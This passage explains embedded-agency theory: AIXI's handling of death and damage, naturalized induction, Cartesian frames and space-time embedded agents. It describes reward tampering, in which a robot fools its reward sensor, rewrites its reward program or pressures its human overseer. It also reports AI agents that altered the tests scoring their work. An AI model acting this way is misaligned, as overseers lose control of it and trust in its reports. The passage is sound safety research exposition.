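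However, subtracting a constant from every reward can change whether the agent prefers to survive. Suppose the robot earns 0.6 per step on average and $\gamma = 0.9$, so staying alive is worth 6 and death is worth 0. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, the robot earns −0.4 per step and staying alive is worth −4, but death is still worth 0. The robot now prefers to destroy itself. In an environment without death, the same subtraction would lower the value of every policy by 10 and leave the robot's choices unchanged.

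Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest that designers could use this as a safety device. An agent with negative rewards would try to destroy itself once it became competent enough, before it could improve itself to a dangerous level. They acknowledge that such an agent would itself be a hazard, and that a fairly safe way for it to destroy itself would be hard to design.

AIXI also has to estimate its chance of death from experience, which includes only events it has survived. Suppose a robot thinks an aisle is equally likely to be safe or to have a 5% chance of destroying it on each trip. Each trip it survives multiplies the odds that the aisle is risky by 0.95, so after 50 trips, the probability it assigns to the risk has fallen from 50% to about 7%. If the aisle is risky and 1,000 such robots use it, about 77 survive 50 trips, and all of the survivors are about 93% sure that it is safe.

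These robots have applied Bayes' rule correctly. Survival is more likely in a safe aisle, and if half of all such aisles were safe, 93% of the surviving robots would be in safe ones. But no robot can observe its own destruction, which would be the strongest evidence that its aisle is dangerous. Martin and colleagues prove that as AIXI keeps surviving, its estimate of the chance that its next action will kill it approaches zero, whatever the true risk. It can still believe that other actions are deadly. If driving off the loading dock would certainly destroy AIXI and it never does so, its safe trips elsewhere give it no evidence that the drop is harmless.

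### Damage that leaves the agent running

Both replies show that AIXI can learn to avoid death, so Yudkowsky's prediction was too strong. They help less when something changes the agent without stopping it.

Suppose a shortcut runs under the leaking pipe. A trip by the shortcut earns 10 and a trip by the normal route earns 9. On one shortcut in ten, water gets into the processor and ruins the program. The robot keeps moving and its camera keeps working, but it never delivers another box. If all the future trips of a working robot are worth 50, the two routes are really worth

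$$\text{shortcut: } 10 + 0.9 \times 50 = 55 \qquad \text{normal route: } 9 + 50 = 59$$

AIXI could predict the leak perfectly and still value the shortcut at $10 + 50 = 60$, because it assumes that it will keep choosing the best actions afterwards. According to *The Problem with AIXI*, it would remain confident that damage to its body can never corrupt its memories, even if it watched the damage happen through a sensor pointed at its own memory.

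Defenders of AIXI reply that its hypotheses include programs in which the world at some point stops responding to AIXI's actions and responds to something else instead, such as a wet processor. Such a program would give the right value of 55. But AIXI would have to believe it before the leak, when the program predicts the same percepts as a shorter one in which AIXI's actions keep working. A program that simulates the warehouse has to insert AIXI's action somewhere, perhaps on the wire from the processor to the wheels, and the simplest such program keeps inserting it there even after the simulated processor has failed.

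Training could still keep the robot away from the pipe by lowering its rewards whenever it comes near. The robot would then avoid the pipe without representing what water does to its program. It would be protected only from dangers that the trainer foresaw or that it learned to avoid by generalising from its training.

### Naturalized induction and bridging hypotheses

Researchers at MIRI use the term naturalized induction for the problem of how an agent should learn about a physical world that produces the agent's thoughts and actions. The natural hypotheses would describe the whole warehouse in physical terms, with the robot as one object among others. But a list of voltages and positions doesn't predict what the robot will see unless we also specify which of these physical facts are its experiences.

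A bridging hypothesis supplies this link. One example is that the voltages in a certain block of memory are the image from the robot's camera. Suppose the warehouse contains two robots of the same model, A in aisle 3 and B in aisle 7. The robot may know all of this and still not know which of the two it is. It then has one physical hypothesis and two bridging hypotheses, one for A and one for B. If its camera shows aisle 3, it rejects the one for B, although it has learned nothing new about the warehouse as a whole.

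This lets the robot learn about damage by watching others, without having to survive an accident itself. It sees a box crush B's processor and sees B stop. If its own experiences and choices depend on a processor of the same kind, it can infer that a falling box would end them too. Similarly, if water makes B drive in circles, the robot can predict that water would change its own choices. AIXI's programs also contain a bridge of sorts, since each outputs percepts, but nothing in them produces AIXI's actions.

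Bridging hypotheses raise new problems. An agent that prefers short descriptions has to count the length of the physics and the bridge together. A 100-bit physical theory with a 40-bit bridge takes 140 bits, and a 110-bit theory with a 20-bit bridge takes 130, so the second pair is about 1,000 times as probable even though its physics is more complicated. The agent's beliefs about physics therefore depend partly on which bridges are easy to describe, and it isn't obvious which ones should be easy. A bridge also has to stay correct when an engineer replaces the camera or moves the robot's memory to another chip. And once the physics predicts the robot's own choices, the robot again has to work out what would follow from an action it won't take.

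Wyeth and Hutter mention one mathematical proposal, infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Kosoy describes in the title as a formal theory of naturalized induction. They class it as a more extreme departure from AIXI than the variants they study.

### A reward computed inside the world

The robot's reward comes from a physical process too. A sensor at the delivery point detects boxes, and a program converts its readings into a number. A robot that could hold a piece of cardboard in front of the sensor would get the same number without delivering anything.

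In 2011, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau studied this possibility with an imaginary device called the delusion box, which an agent can program to change the observations it receives from the environment. An agent that maximises reward programs the box to show it the highest possible reward at every step. Muehlhauser (2013), in *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, compares this to rats that scientists allowed to stimulate the reward circuits of their own brains. Ring and Orseau found that an agent that seeks only knowledge of its environment has no reason to use the box, because it can learn nothing from a signal it wrote itself.

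Suppose the reward-maximising robot can receive 10 now and 10 every fifth step after that by delivering boxes. With $\gamma = 0.9$, this plan is worth about 24. The robot could instead spend ten steps without reward getting to the sensor and then receive 10 at every step, which is worth $0.9^{10} \times 100$, or about 35. Even if the robot correctly predicts that it will no longer be delivering boxes, it will choose the second plan, because its task is to maximise the signal.

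Researchers call such interference reward tampering. The robot could fool the sensor or rewrite the program that turns readings into rewards, and preventing each would take different measures. The table compares three ways the robot could score its plans, assuming that each kind of tampering takes ten steps and that the robot then stops delivering.

| What the robot maximises | Deliver boxes | Fool the sensor | Rewrite the reward program |
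|---|---|---|---|
| The reward signal it will receive | 24 | 35 | 35 |
| Its present reward program, applied to future sensor readings | 24 | 35 | 0 |
| Its present reward program, applied to the deliveries its model predicts | 24 | 0 | 0 |

A robot that judges the future by its present reward program gains nothing by rewriting that program, for the same reason that the ideal self-modifying agent keeps its own, but it still gains by fooling the sensor. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* argues for the approach in the table's last row, in which the agent assigns values to states of its learned model of the environment instead of to its observations. The agent then needs a model accurate enough to distinguish a delivered box from a piece of cardboard, and some way to identify what represents "delivered box" in that model.

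When people supply the rewards, the agent can also tamper with the people. The robot might pressure the warehouse manager into approving whatever it does. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* proposes a utility function that evaluates an outcome at one time by the values people hold at another. If the robot uses the manager's values from before it applied any pressure, the manager's later approval does not affect its evaluation. But the designer must then decide which later changes in people's values are legitimate.

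*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* cites Ring and Orseau's work for the claim that AIXI eventually hijacks its reward, so nobody could make it solve arbitrary tasks. The paper proposes an agent called BoMAI ("boxed myopic AI"), which works in a sealed room with a human operator. BoMAI is designed to maximize only the rewards in the current episode, which ends when the door opens, so anything it caused in the outside world would come too late to raise its reward. The room physically recreates the fixed channels that Hutter's model assumes.

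In 2025 and 2026, developers and outside evaluators reported that some AI agents had altered or exploited the tests and scoring programs used to evaluate their work instead of doing the task.

### Letting the environment compute the agent

Orseau and Ring remove the separation between agent and environment in two steps. In the first, the environment stores the agent's program and memory and can change them, but an outside machine with unlimited computing power still runs the program. In the second, the environment also runs the program. They call the result space-time embedded intelligence.

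The agent is now a string of bits in the environment, such as the contents of one tape of a Turing machine. Let $\pi_1$ be the string that the programmers write at the start, and let $\pi_t$ be what that part of the environment contains at step $t$. Separate actions and observations disappear, because the environment can read and write any part of the string. All that remains is the sequence $\pi_1, \pi_2, \pi_3, \ldots$, and its value after step $t$ is

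$$V(\pi_{1:t}) = \sum_{\pi_{t+1}} \rho(\pi_{t+1} \mid \pi_{1:t})\,\big[\gamma_{t+1}\,u(\pi_{1:t+1}) + V(\pi_{1:t+1})\big]$$

Here $\rho$ is the probability that the environment turns the present string into $\pi_{t+1}$, $u$ is the utility of the sequence so far, and $\gamma_{t+1}$ is the weight of that step. The best agent is the starting string with the highest value among those of at most $\tilde{l}$ bits:

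$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi_1 \in \Pi^{\tilde{l}}} V(\pi_1)$$

The limit applies only to the starting string, which can grow later if the environment has room. Without a limit, the best starting string might be infinitely long.

Orseau and Ring illustrate the definition with the Game of Life. With a limit of 10,000 bits, the programmers can set the colours of a square of 100 by 100 cells. Some cells form a pattern that serves as the agent's "heart", and the utility is 1 at each step while the heart is intact and 0 afterwards. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, can destroy the heart. If a bare heart survives for 500 steps on average and a heart with a mechanism that deflects gliders survives for 2,000, the second is the better agent. The heart may drift out of the original square, and the boundary between agent and environment may disappear. The agent doesn't have to contain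 the utility function.

This definition covers every kind of damage in the warehouse. If water changes the program, $\rho$ gives the probabilities of the altered programs, and each altered program determines what happens next. The definition needs no separate limit on planning time, because the environment determines how much the agent can compute. Unlike AIXI, an agent defined this way could in principle predict that people will give it new sensors or better code.

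The definition leaves almost everything to $\rho$. Orseau and Ring admit that "we greatly lack insight" into $\rho$, since it stands for the universe we live in. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* objects that the framework can't be the basis of a solution because Orseau and Ring give no way to calculate $\rho$'s values. Wyeth and Hutter think the framework captures all the problems of embeddedness, but they aren't convinced it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little.

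The definition also relies on someone outside the agent to work out how every possible starting string would fare and select the best. The agent can't do this for itself. Orseau and Ring accept that only the programmers who write $\pi_1$ really choose anything, and add that the programmers are part of the environment. They also acknowledge that when an embedded agent calculates the consequences of its actions, calculating affects the environment, so the calculation refers to itself. Their definition avoids this problem by comparing finished agents. The best agent will handle self-reference as well as its environment requires, but the definition doesn't show how.

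MIRI's *New paper* (2014) announced work by Benja Fallenstein and Soares on agents that reason about their own future versions. They study a model based on formal logic in which an agent treats its successors as an ordinary part of the environment. With a naive approach, the agent can put off an important task forever. For example, a robot that has to report a gas leak might reason every day that it doesn't need to, because tomorrow's version will. Tomorrow's version reasons the same way, so the leak is never reported.

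### Many ways to divide one world

Space-time embedding removes the boundary between agent and environment. Cartesian frames, which Scott Garrabrant introduced, keep a boundary but allow many of them in the same world. As Marks (2024), in *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations*, sets out the definition, a frame over a set $W$ of possible worlds is a triple

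$$C = (A, E, \cdot)$$

where $A$ is the set of options for the agent, $E$ is the set of options for the environment, and $a \cdot e$ is the world in $W$ that results from $a$ and $e$ together. A world here is a complete history, so it includes whatever happens to the agent.

Suppose the robot can drive under a damaged shelf or around it, and the shelf can hold or fall:

| | Shelf holds | Shelf falls |
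|---|---|---|
| Drive under | $w_1$: robot on time | $w_2$: robot destroyed |
| Drive around | $w_3$: robot late | $w_4$: robot late |

The robot's destruction is simply one of the four worlds. An agent can ensure a set of worlds $S$ if one of its options leads to $S$ whatever the environment does, and it can prevent $S$ if one of its options always leads outside $S$:

$$\text{Ensure}(C) = \{S \subseteq W : \exists a\, \forall e,\; a \cdot e \in S\}$$

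$$\text{Prevent}(C) = \{S \subseteq W : \exists a\, \forall e,\; a \cdot e \notin S\}$$

An agent controls $S$ if it can both ensure $S$ and prevent it. The robot can ensure its survival by driving around the shelf, but it can't prevent its survival, because no row consists only of destruction. In this sense it doesn't control whether it survives, though it does control which route it takes.

The same four worlds can be divided into agent and environment in other ways. If a technician decides whether to bolt the shelf in place, one can treat the technician as the agent and the robot as the environment, which swaps the rows and columns. The technician can then ensure that the robot survives by bolting the shelf, but can't ensure that it arrives on time. One can also treat the robot and the technician as a single agent with four options, in an environment with only one possible state. This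 agent controls everything, including whether the robot survives.

A frame can also represent observation. The agent can observe whether the shelf holds if, for any two of its options, it has another that matches the first when the shelf holds and the second when it falls. The robot in the table has no such option. With a sensor that showed in time whether the shelf would hold, it would have four options: always drive under, always drive around, drive under only if the shelf holds, and drive under only if it falls. By choosing the third, it could be on time whenever possible and never be destroyed.

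Marks calls a frame "a dualistic carving of the world" in which the agent is still embedded. To include several agents, Marks adds a dimension to the table for each one. A technician, a robot and a forklift driver with two options each would need a two-by-two-by-two table with eight worlds.

Frames make it possible to compare different boundaries precisely, but they contain no probabilities and no method of learning, and the definition doesn't determine which boundary to use. Within each frame, every option of the agent combines with every option of the environment, so the agent's action is still free. This matters when the environment contains a copy of the agent. Suppose two identical robots are at opposite ends of a narrow aisle, and the first is the agent. A frame could have two columns for the second robot, one in which it enters and one in which it waits, or a single column in which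 it does whatever the first robot does. Both frames are valid, and choosing between them means taking a side in the dispute between causal and evidential decision theory.
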